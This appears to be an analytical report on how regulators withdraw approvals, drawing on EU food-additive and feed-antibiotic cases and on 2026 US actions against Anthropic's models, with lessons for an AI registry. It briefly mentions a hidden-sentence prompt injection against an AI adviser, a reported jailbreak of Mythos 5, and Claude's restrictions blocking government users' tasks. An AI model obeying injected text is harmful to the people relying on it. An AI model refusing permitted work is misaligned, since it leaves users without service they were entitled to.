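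EFSA's panel faced the same gap in 2010, because no company had sent it a new file. It estimated that the children who consumed the most dye took in up to 0.14 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, just below the European limit but nearly twice the figure that the joint committee had withdrawn. When the European Commission left the dye off the 2011 list, it cited two reasons: the panel had not been able to reach a conclusion, and the dye was not being used.

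The Commission removed another colour, E 160f, without any new finding on safety, because the manufacturer had stopped offering it and no company would support its re-evaluation. But missing data do not force the Commission to act. Brown FK remained legal for about 26 years after the joint committee withdrew its acceptable daily intake for the colour.

An AI registry could use this ground against a tool whose supplier has stopped answering questions. The registry would have to show that it had asked for specific evidence by a certain date and had not received it, but it would not have to prove that the tool was faulty. Withdrawing approval is easiest when few people use the tool. If half the city's departments depended on it, the registry's staff would be under pressure to keep extending the deadline.

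### Red 2G, titanium dioxide and damage to genes

Red 2G and titanium dioxide lost their approvals over possible genotoxicity (damage to genetic material). If a substance causes cancer by damaging genes, toxicologists generally assume that even a small dose carries some risk, so they cannot set an acceptable daily intake (ADI), which requires a harmless dose.

EU law allowed the dye Red 2G (E 128) only in breakfast sausages and burger meat that contained some cereal or vegetables. Its acceptable daily intake dated from 1975. In July 2007 EFSA announced that the body converts much of the dye into aniline, which causes cancer in animals. Because of new evidence, EFSA's panel could no longer rule out gene damage as the cause of those cancers.

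The panel adopted this opinion on 5 July, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 884/2007* (2007) suspended the dye on 26 July. The Commission used an emergency power that applies only when a food is "likely to constitute a serious risk to human health" and member states cannot contain the risk well enough themselves. Shops could still sell sausages already on the market until their use-by date. A few more weeks of eating the dye would have added little risk, because the danger came from eating it for years.

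EFSA also said it would look at Red 2G again if researchers showed that aniline causes tumours only above a certain dose, or through a mechanism that is not relevant to humans. In 2011, without a second assessment, the Commission made the temporary suspension permanent by leaving the dye off the new Union list. The only reason it cited was the suspension itself.

Titanium dioxide (E 171), a white pigment used in sweets, chewing gum and icing, took much longer. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022) sets out the history:

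1. In September 2016 EFSA found no cause for concern at current intakes. It lacked the data to set an ADI, however, and asked for more tests and a better description of the pigment's particle sizes.
2. Companies supplied data on particle size. In July 2019 EFSA concluded that it should look at the toxicology again under its 2018 guidance on nanoparticles (extremely small particles).
3. In May 2021 it reported that it could not rule out genotoxicity and that titanium dioxide "can no longer be considered safe" in food.
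4. In January 2022 the Commission ended the pigment's use in food. It kept the entry for medicines.

Some of the nanoparticle studies behind the 2021 opinion had already been published when EFSA cleared titanium dioxide in 2016, but the panel had not considered them relevant then. In 2021 it did not identify any new study that could settle the remaining doubts, so manufacturers had no equivalent of the conditions it had set for Red 2G.

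Assessors elsewhere reached different conclusions. Health Canada and the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand reviewed the pigment in 2022 and found no convincing evidence that it is dangerous in food. In 2023 the joint expert committee kept it in the category of additives that need no numerical limit. Britain's toxicity committee judged in 2024 that it was unlikely to pose a health risk in the amounts people eat.

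The assessors disagreed about the food pigment titanium dioxide partly because they differed on which studies were relevant. Many of the worrying experiments used pure nanoparticles, dispersed in liquid to keep them apart, whereas the pigment in food consists mostly of larger particles and clumps. Health Canada gave more weight to studies of the pigment as sold. EFSA considered the nanoparticle studies relevant because the pigment contains some particles of that size. The assessors also differed over the burden of proof, since EFSA asked whether it could rule out harm and the others asked whether the evidence pointed to any. When the data are incomplete, those two questions can easily lead to opposite conclusions.

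Both colours raised similar concerns about genetic damage, yet the Commission took three weeks to act on Red 2G and eight months on titanium dioxide. Before acting on titanium dioxide, it asked the EU's medicines agency whether drug makers could manage without the pigment, and the agency warned of shortages. Because EFSA had identified no immediate health concern, the Commission also gave food companies another six months to adjust.

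An AI registry would often face the situation that EFSA faced in 2019, because researchers keep finding new ways to attack models. Suppose the city housing office's adviser passed every test last year, and someone then shows that a sentence hidden in a scanned letter can change its recommendation. The old test results are still accurate, but they no longer show that the adviser, or any other component that passed those tests, is safe. The registry should therefore retest them all instead of removing only the one that was attacked first.

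### Avoparcin and the Pfizer judgment

Avoparcin belongs to the same family of antibiotics as vancomycin, which hospitals rely on for some of the most serious infections. Denmark and Germany feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to both drugs and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. The 1970 feed law let a member state with detailed grounds suspend an additive temporarily, so both countries suspended avoparcin without waiting for the Commission.

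The Commission then asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition. It answered in May 1996 that evidence needed to establish cause and effect was missing, and that there was no need to reserve such antibiotics for human medicine. But the committee accepted that the two countries had raised serious questions. It advised against approving any similar antibiotic for feed, and said the authorities should reconsider avoparcin at once if someone showed that resistance could pass from animals to people.

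The European Commission banned avoparcin in January 1997. It acknowledged that the data did not establish the risk, but said they did not exclude it either. The ban was meant to be temporary, and the Commission gave itself until the end of 1998 to re-examine it using new research and a surveillance programme. Companies that sold the additives were to do much of the surveillance. The ban outlasted that deadline, and in 2006 the EU banned all use of antibiotics as growth promoters.

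In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance considered whether authorities could lawfully ban a product on evidence like this. In December 1998 the Council had banned four more feed antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban.

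The court ruled against Pfizer, holding that authorities need not wait until a risk has proved real and serious, because by then people may already have been harmed. However, they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and the available data must adequately support the conclusion that the risk exists.

The court also held that the Council could reject the committee's conclusion if it gave specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the committee's. It found that the Council had done this, partly by relying on findings in the committee's own report.

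This standard rules out guesswork but leaves a lot of room for judgement. Pfizer could reasonably object that almost any antibiotic meets it, since bacteria can develop resistance to all of them. The better defence of the ban is that farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin at some extra cost, while doctors who lose their last effective antibiotic have nothing to replace it with.

### Starting and contesting a withdrawal

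Like any other change to the Union list, a withdrawal can start on the Commission's initiative or after an application. General food law also lets a member state take interim measures if it has told the Commission about a risk and the Commission has not acted. France suspended titanium dioxide in food from January 2020, more than a year before EFSA changed its opinion.

Local suspensions let the country that sees a problem first protect its own people, and they put pressure on everyone else to look at the evidence. They also split the market, which the 1962 list was meant to prevent. To limit this, European law makes the suspension temporary and requires the country to send its reasons to the other countries.

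In the Red 2G regulation, which takes up two pages of the EU's Official Journal, the Commission names the legal power it used, describes EFSA's finding, says what might change it and explains what happens to existing stock. This was enough detail for a sausage maker who disagreed to know exactly what to dispute.

A company normally has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal. Such cases are hard to win because judges do not redo the science, but they do check whether the experts considered everything relevant. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a decision to classify certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. The scientific committee had used an unsuitable figure for the density of the particles when judging whether a key rat study was reliable. The case did not concern food, so the ban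 on titanium dioxide in food stands.

### The US testing framework

The US government had no positive list of AI models in 2026, so it had no entries to remove. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the scheme.

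The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, points out that the order could not lawfully have done so, because the president invoked no law that would allow it. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The public therefore cannot check what a model must do to pass, or what would make the government reverse its decision about one.

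The think tank's title refers mainly to what happened outside the framework. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for wider release. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it had just seen what happened to its competitor Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

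Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026 were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version and had safeguards against uses such as hacking (Brennan Center, 2026). In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from both models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

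The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. The order therefore had the practical effect of withdrawing the models, although it only restricted who could use them.

Most of what is known about the government's case comes from third parties. According to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House was reportedly worried that China could use it. If that was true, the government had good reasons to act quickly and say little. A model that helps someone find flaws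 in a power company's software can do harm within hours, and publishing a working jailbreak would spread it.

Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would stop almost every new release.

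That last argument is stronger than the rest, because outsiders can assess it without seeing the secret evidence. If all comparable models have the same weakness, withdrawing one removes little risk. The government could have answered that Fable 5 was more capable than its competitors, so the same weakness mattered more. It would have needed a test to show that, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes there was no report of an expert-led evaluation.

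Some critics did not object to the power itself. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The main US export-control law, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review. If the department relied on that law, Anthropic could have appealed within the department or argued in court that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. Its customers had even fewer options, since the order was addressed to the company.

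The letter, as Anthropic described it, also did not say what would restore access. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The announcement, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, gives no reason for the change. Other developers could not tell from it whether Anthropic had fixed something, whether the government had changed its assessment, or how to avoid the same controls.

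### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a separate dispute with Anthropic. The facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic already held several approvals for government work. It had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its main model, Claude, had passed the highest level of review under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services.

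In late 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, he announced on social media that he was having it designated a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of certain defence systems. He also barred every military contractor from doing business with it, and the president told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

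The Pentagon used two laws to formalise its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so Anthropic brought two cases. It sued in California under one law. The other law lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The government gave its written reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. An under secretary, Emil Michael, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He added that the company wanted a say in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile in the press. In court, the government moved away from the idea of interference during an operation and argued instead that a future version of the model could contain hidden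 flaws that its engineers might not detect.

Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the department has installed it. Each new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The government did not dispute this evidence in the California case.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law also required the department to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but its records did not show which alternatives it had considered. The day after the designation, the under secretary had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was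 a saboteur.

The Washington court ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found that the department had acted because of an essential contract term, not the company's views, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary tasks.

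The rulings concern different designations, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but the California judge set aside the other designation and the wider ban on dealing with the company. The courts contradict each other on notice and motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

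The courts' views of the risk are easier to reconcile. Anthropic cannot access a running copy, which undermines the fear of sabotage mid-operation. But it trains the next version, and a buyer may reasonably worry about what that version will refuse to do. Claude had refused some tasks before. In the example the government cited most often, however, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

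Worry about refusals is a good reason to buy another product but a poor reason to call the supplier a security threat. The government had milder options. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, it could have ended contracts, declined to renew them, told particular contractors not to use Anthropic, or sought to exclude the company under the ordinary procurement rules.

The reasons also reached Anthropic late. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic (2026)), the company received the full determination in the Washington case on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The department never set out a test that would restore the company's standing. MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* reports that Anthropic asked the department on 17 April to rescind the label. In early June the department confirmed it instead, and Anthropic complained that it should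 have been told sooner (Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). Judging by the February ultimatum, agreement on the contract term would most likely have changed the department's mind, and that term has nothing to do with testing the model.

### Powers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the food regime because it sets out who may take a system off the market and how. The Act defines "withdrawal" as stopping further supply and "recall" as getting a system back from its users or disabling it.

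For most high-risk systems, the power belongs to national market surveillance authorities, which also police products such as toys and machinery. Anyone who believes that a system breaks the Act can complain to them. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
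3. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, and it tells the Commission and the other member states why.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must follow it. If somebody does object, the Commission decides.

This resembles what happened with avoparcin, where two countries acted first and the rest followed. If a system complies with every rule in the Act but is still dangerous, the authority can also order the company to remove the danger. Few providers of Annex III systems are likely to face such orders soon, because their main duties do not apply until December 2027.

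The Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", and has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. Oddly, the Act sets a stricter condition for a milder step. Before the Commission can require measures that reduce a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The courts would probably expect similar evidence for a withdrawal, given what they said in the Pfizer case, but the Act would be clearer if it included this requirement.

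Authorities must tell the company how to challenge a measure and the exact grounds for it, so the company also knows what it would have to repair. They must normally hear the company first and allow it at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act at once, but must then hear the company as soon as possible. The Act does not guarantee that the public will see the full reasons.

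Under rules like these, a government could still have stopped Fable 5 within a day. It would then have had to explain the jailbreak to Anthropic, in confidence if necessary, and reconsider its decision after the company replied.

### Grounds for withdrawal in an AI registry

An AI registry should decide in advance which grounds justify a withdrawal and what evidence each of them needs. The food cases suggest four.

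| Ground | Food precedent | What the registry must show | What restores approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Brown FK | It asked for specific evidence by a set date and did not receive it. | The evidence, if it is good enough |
| Likely serious harm | Red 2G | Someone has demonstrated the fault, and a narrower limit would not contain it. | A repair that passes the test that exposed the fault |
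| Failure under a better test | Titanium dioxide | The new test is sounder than the old one, and similar components face it too. | Passing the new test |
| Plausible but unproven harm | Avoparcin | Some evidence supports the risk, and the harm would be hard to undo. | The results of a study, due by a set date |

The last ground is the easiest to abuse, because people can imagine serious harm from almost any capable system. The Pfizer rule against purely hypothetical risks would help. The registry should also consider what people would use instead. If the housing office lost its adviser, caseworkers could read the files themselves, so the office could reasonably act on fairly weak evidence. But a hospital might do more harm by switching off the software that spots strokes on scans than by keeping it.

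A suspension should need less evidence than a permanent withdrawal, as long as it ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it with reasons. The Red 2G case shows why the end date matters. Any caseworker who sees the adviser recommend something plainly wrong should be able to request a suspension, and a manager on duty should be able to order one the same day. Tenants also need a way to report problems, because they are the first to notice when a payment stops.

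Doubts about a supplier need a separate procedure. A food additive's entry covers the substance regardless of who makes it, so the Commission never had to judge whether a dye company was trustworthy. An AI registry will sometimes have to judge suppliers, because customers of a hosted model depend on the supplier not to change it secretly. If the registry finds that a supplier has made a secret change, it has grounds to remove all of that supplier's hosted components. If the supplier has only refused a contract term or criticised the city in a newspaper, the city can stop buying from it, but the registry should keep its components listed.

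## What happens after withdrawal

When a withdrawal takes effect, the component is usually still in shops, in other companies' products and in people's routines. Delisting it is quick, but phasing it out of use can take years.

### Titanium dioxide in sweets and in pills

The European ban on titanium dioxide in food took effect on 7 February 2022. Companies could place foods made under the old rules on the market until 7 August, and shops could sell those foods until their best-before or use-by dates. Chewing gum with a long shelf life could therefore remain on sale long after the ban.

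The European Commission also had to correct the entry for potassium aluminium silicate (E 555), a carrier for pigments, by deleting its mention of titanium dioxide as one of those pigments.

Medicines were a much bigger problem. Drug makers may use only colours on the food list, the same rule that applied to canthaxanthin, so deleting titanium dioxide would have removed it from pills as well. The Commission therefore kept its name and number on the list but added a footnote banning the pigment from all food. It called this exception provisional, told drug companies to look for replacements, and promised to review it by February 2025.

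The European Medicines Agency's *Feedback from European Medicine Agency (EMA) to the EU Commission request* (2024) reports that about 91,000 human medicines and 1,600 veterinary medicines depended on titanium dioxide. The pigment makes tablets opaque, which protects some drugs from light, and helps people tell one pill from another. Companies had screened more than 2,000 combinations of ingredients and studied 20 alternative coatings in detail. All 20 performed worse overall and typically needed about twice as much coating. The agency concluded that removing the pigment was feasible for fewer than 5% of medicines. Even if someone found a good replacement, a phase-out would take more than 12 years.

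In August 2025, six months late, the Commission decided to keep the exception, as Eglovitch reported in *European Commission* (2025). Switzerland also bans the pigment in food but allows it in medicines, according to Swissmedic's *Use of titanium dioxide in medicinal products* (2025). Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, called the Commission's decision unfortunate and had earlier asked whether the pigment could be "bad in food but fine in health products".

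Keeping titanium dioxide in medicines after its removal from food can be justified, because going without a heart drug is worse than eating sweets that are less white. But the manufacturers who researched the alternatives would also have had to pay for any change. The European Medicines Agency's experts found their account realistic. Even so, companies had little reason to find a replacement, since they could keep using the pigment as long as nothing else worked. A new colour would also have to be added to the list of permitted food additives before drug makers could use it.

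An AI registry will need similar exceptions. If it withdrew a model that most departments used to summarise letters, it might let a hospital keep the model for translating emergency calls until a replacement was ready. Someone other than the hospital or its supplier should test the alternatives. The exception, like a suspension, should have an end date.

### Notice periods for retired models

AI developers regularly retire old models. Anthropic attributes its retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models available (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Retirement affects dependent systems in much the same way as a withdrawal, although it is a commercial decision and does not imply that the model is unsafe.

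OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months' for specialised variants and as little as two weeks' for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its list of retirements does not explain the shorter notice, and a poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*.

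When a model is retired, whatever customers have built on it also stops working. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the base model, so an office that had paid to train and test its own version would lose it the same day. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. An organisation that had bought such a workflow from a contractor might not have known which model it used.

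One model can also have several end dates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 but let business customers keep it in their custom assistants until 3 April (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers who use it through their own software have until January 2027.

Names cause confusion too. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether a notice about gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 covered only that dated version or the alias gpt-5-mini as well. OpenAI's list shows both are ending. The developer quoted a shutdown date of 10 December, while the list gives 11 December.

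OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching. Switching takes longer for an approved system, because the replacement needs its own assessment. If a registry took six months to assess a model and the supplier gave three months' notice, the department would have nothing approved to use for three months. The registry could require longer notice in its contracts, or approve a fallback in advance. It should also keep its own copy of the tests, since OpenAI scheduled its hosted testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks before the GPT-5 shutdown.

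### Resistance after the avoparcin ban

Farmers stopped using avoparcin when governments banned it, but resistant bacteria remained in their animals. Denmark monitored *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can cause serious infections in hospital patients. Aarestrup, Seyfarth and colleagues reported in 2001 that in broiler chickens, the share of these bacteria resistant to avoparcin and vancomycin fell from 72.7% in 1995, the year of the Danish ban, to 5.8% in 2000. In pigs, it stayed near 20% until 1997.

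The pigs were still receiving another antibiotic, tylosin. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) explains that nearly all the resistant bacteria in pigs belonged to one strain, which carried genes for resistance to vancomycin and tylosin on the same mobile piece of DNA. Tylosin killed competing bacteria, which helped this strain survive and preserved both genes. Farmers sharply reduced their use of tylosin in 1998, and by 2000 the vancomycin-resistant share in pigs had fallen to 6%.

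Something similar may have happened in Norwegian chickens, with the replacement for avoparcin contributing to the problem. Farmers had used avoparcin to prevent a gut disease, and when the disease returned after the 1995 ban, they switched to another drug, narasin. *Significant reduction of vancomycin resistant E. faecium in the Norwegian broiler population* (Simm, Slettemeås and colleagues, 2019) reports that all 77 vancomycin-resistant samples tested were also less susceptible to narasin. *Genomic characterization of vancomycin-resistant enterococci in Norwegian poultry* (Frederiksen, Urdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 sequenced samples from chickens and turkeys. The bacteria belonged to at least 15 genetic types, but all carried the genes for resistance to both drugs on similar plasmids, which are loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

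The Norwegian industry had stopped using narasin routinely by 2016, and national surveys found no vancomycin-resistant enterococci in broilers in 2018, 2020, 2022 or 2024. Farmers also improved cleaning and disinfection in the same period, so the withdrawal may not have been the only cause. In Sweden, according to *Polyether ionophore resistance in a one health perspective*, resistance fell from more than 40% of flocks in 2005 to 11% of samples in 2015 while farmers kept using narasin. Simm and colleagues think the drug slowed the decline without preventing it.

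How quickly resistance seemed to disappear depended on how scientists tested for it. In Norway's standard method, a laboratory grew bacteria from each sample and tested one randomly chosen *E. faecium* colony. The results estimate what share of the bacteria is resistant. A selective method grows the sample on a plate containing vancomycin, where only resistant bacteria survive, so it detects even a few. In 2002 the standard method found resistance in 3.5% of the bacteria tested, while the selective method found it in 91% of the samples.

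The Danish figures came from a non-selective method. Other studies still found resistant bacteria in a high percentage of poultry flocks several years after the ban, and *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* reports that a selective method detected them in 47% of broiler faeces even after 15 years. Both sets of results can be right, because most flocks could carry a small number of resistant bacteria.

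*Retrospective evidence for a biological cost of vancomycin resistance determinants*, by Johnsen, Townsend and colleagues, fits the Danish data with a model in which resistant bacteria reproduce less successfully than susceptible ones once farmers stop using avoparcin. In the best-fitting version, the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria fell by 63% a year until 1998 but by only 15% a year after that. At the slower rate, resistance would not disappear from Danish poultry until about 2065. The researchers call these estimates crude, and the later Norwegian surveys suggest that resistance can fall below detectable levels much sooner. The researchers also conclude that the remaining resistant bacteria would quickly take over again if farmers resumed using drugs of this type.

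The ban still achieved much of its purpose, because people were far less likely to encounter these bacteria through food. Danish researchers who screened 485 healthy volunteers from 2002 onwards found only five resistant samples.

### What an AI system leaves behind

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes what can remain in an organisation after it switches off an AI system. Records may still contain the system's classifications, procedures may still rely on its output, and staff may no longer be able to do the work themselves. People harmed by the system may still be waiting for a remedy.

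The best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority flagged possibly fraudulent claims with a self-learning algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was not the only cause of the harm, since the authority also applied harsh repayment rules, but switching it off did not help families already in debt.

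Frimpong's other example, a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, provides much less evidence. Reporters described the bias, but nobody has published an independent account of whether the tool changed how recruiters judged applicants afterwards. Such effects may often go unrecorded because organisations have no reason to look for them.

In the city housing office, a withdrawn adviser could still affect decisions through its replacement. If the office trained a new model on last year's decisions, including those in which caseworkers followed bad advice, the new model could learn the same mistakes. Like the tylosin that farmers gave to pigs, the training would preserve something the withdrawal was meant to remove. The office should mark every decision in which the adviser played a part and leave it out of the training data until somebody has checked it.

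The office's method of checking matters as much as the laboratory's. Suppose the adviser's mistakes remain in 200 of the office's 20,000 files, or 1%. A random check of 50 files would have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of missing all of them. If caseworkers instead searched the logs for the adviser's code, they would find every file it had worked on, and could start with those in which it recommended ending a subsidy.

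The office can review past decisions only if it has kept the logs. The EU's AI Act generally requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after placing a system on the market. If a provider finds that its system breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the organisations using it. The Act does not require those organisations to reopen past decisions, and a tenant may discover a mistake long after six months have passed. The office should therefore keep the logs for at least as long as people can challenge its decisions.

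Frimpong proposes a decommissioning procedure that covers much of this. The organisation preserves the system's outputs and logs, checks its data and working methods for lasting effects, and tests whether staff can do the task unaided. It also gives affected people a way to seek redress and names an officer responsible for the remaining problems. In some cases investigators will also need the old model, because the logs may show what it recommended but not why. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires, which at least makes it possible to rerun old cases. A registry could require its suppliers to do the same.

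### Copies that stay in use

A banned food dye eventually runs out, because the company can destroy its remaining stock and people will eat the rest. Withdrawing an AI component is harder because its files can be copied indefinitely and the publisher usually doesn't know who has them.

Before open-weight language models became common, some image datasets stayed in use after they were withdrawn. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million images of public figures and other people whose faces appeared online, and Duke University took down DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people walking across its campus. Both removals followed criticism that the people pictured had not agreed to be included. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a 2021 study of these two datasets and a third, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers. They found that both withdrawn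 datasets were still available and that researchers continued to use them and the datasets derived from them.

Part of the problem was poor communication. Microsoft said it had removed its dataset because the research challenge it was made for had ended, which gave other researchers no reason to delete their copies. A clearer notice might have persuaded more researchers to do so, though it could not have reached everyone.

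Withdrawn models reappear in the same way. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the open-weight model WizardLM-2 and took it down almost immediately, saying they had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded it and soon posted copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a copy went up there under another account. The model's licence allowed redistribution, and the copy was useful to people whose software depended on the model.

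Other copies are plainly harmful. The model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Many of the models imitated women and could produce sexual images of them without their consent.

A registry cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, but an organisation can search its own computers for the hash of a withdrawn model and block matching files. Converted or fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so this search will catch careless users more reliably than determined ones. Before approving an open-weight model, a registry should therefore assume that copies with any fault discovered later will continue to circulate outside its control.

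### Substitutes without a code

Withdrawal can also lead people to use something the list does not cover. Even without a ban, food manufacturers have replaced additives whose E numbers put shoppers off. Ham and bacon makers traditionally add nitrites (E 249 and E 250), but some have instead used celery or spinach extract rich in nitrate, along with bacteria that turn the nitrate into nitrite. The meat then contains the same preservative and can form the same nitrosamines, but the label need not show an E number if the extract is accepted as a vegetable ingredient.

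In 2018 the committee of EU member states that oversees food additives confirmed that using such extracts for preservation counts as using an additive, so the practice needs approval. Because the extract's name sounds like an ordinary ingredient, inspectors must look at what it does in the ham. In the United States, manufacturers could sell similar products as "uncured", although Consumer Reports found in 2019 that these products had essentially the same nitrite levels as cured meats.

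The same trick is easier to use against an AI registry. If the registry withdrew a plug-in that suspended rent payments, a department could write a short script to do the same thing and argue that a script was not a tool. When the registry withdraws a product, it should therefore also name the function that has to stop.

Individual users can also find substitutes, as happened in Italy in 2023. On 31 March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, treated the sudden block as a natural experiment. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software, and compared the change among Italians with the change among programmers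 in other European countries over the same days. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes measures the effect of the block.

Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. To study circumvention, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures matched Italy's. Relative to that mix, Italy had more web searches for tools that bypass blocks and more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. These national figures suggest that many people tried to get round the block, but they do not show whether the programmers did.

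In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found more mixed effects among more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The fall of one half should therefore not be read as a general estimate of the effect of such a block. Neither study had data on which programmers had been using ChatGPT.

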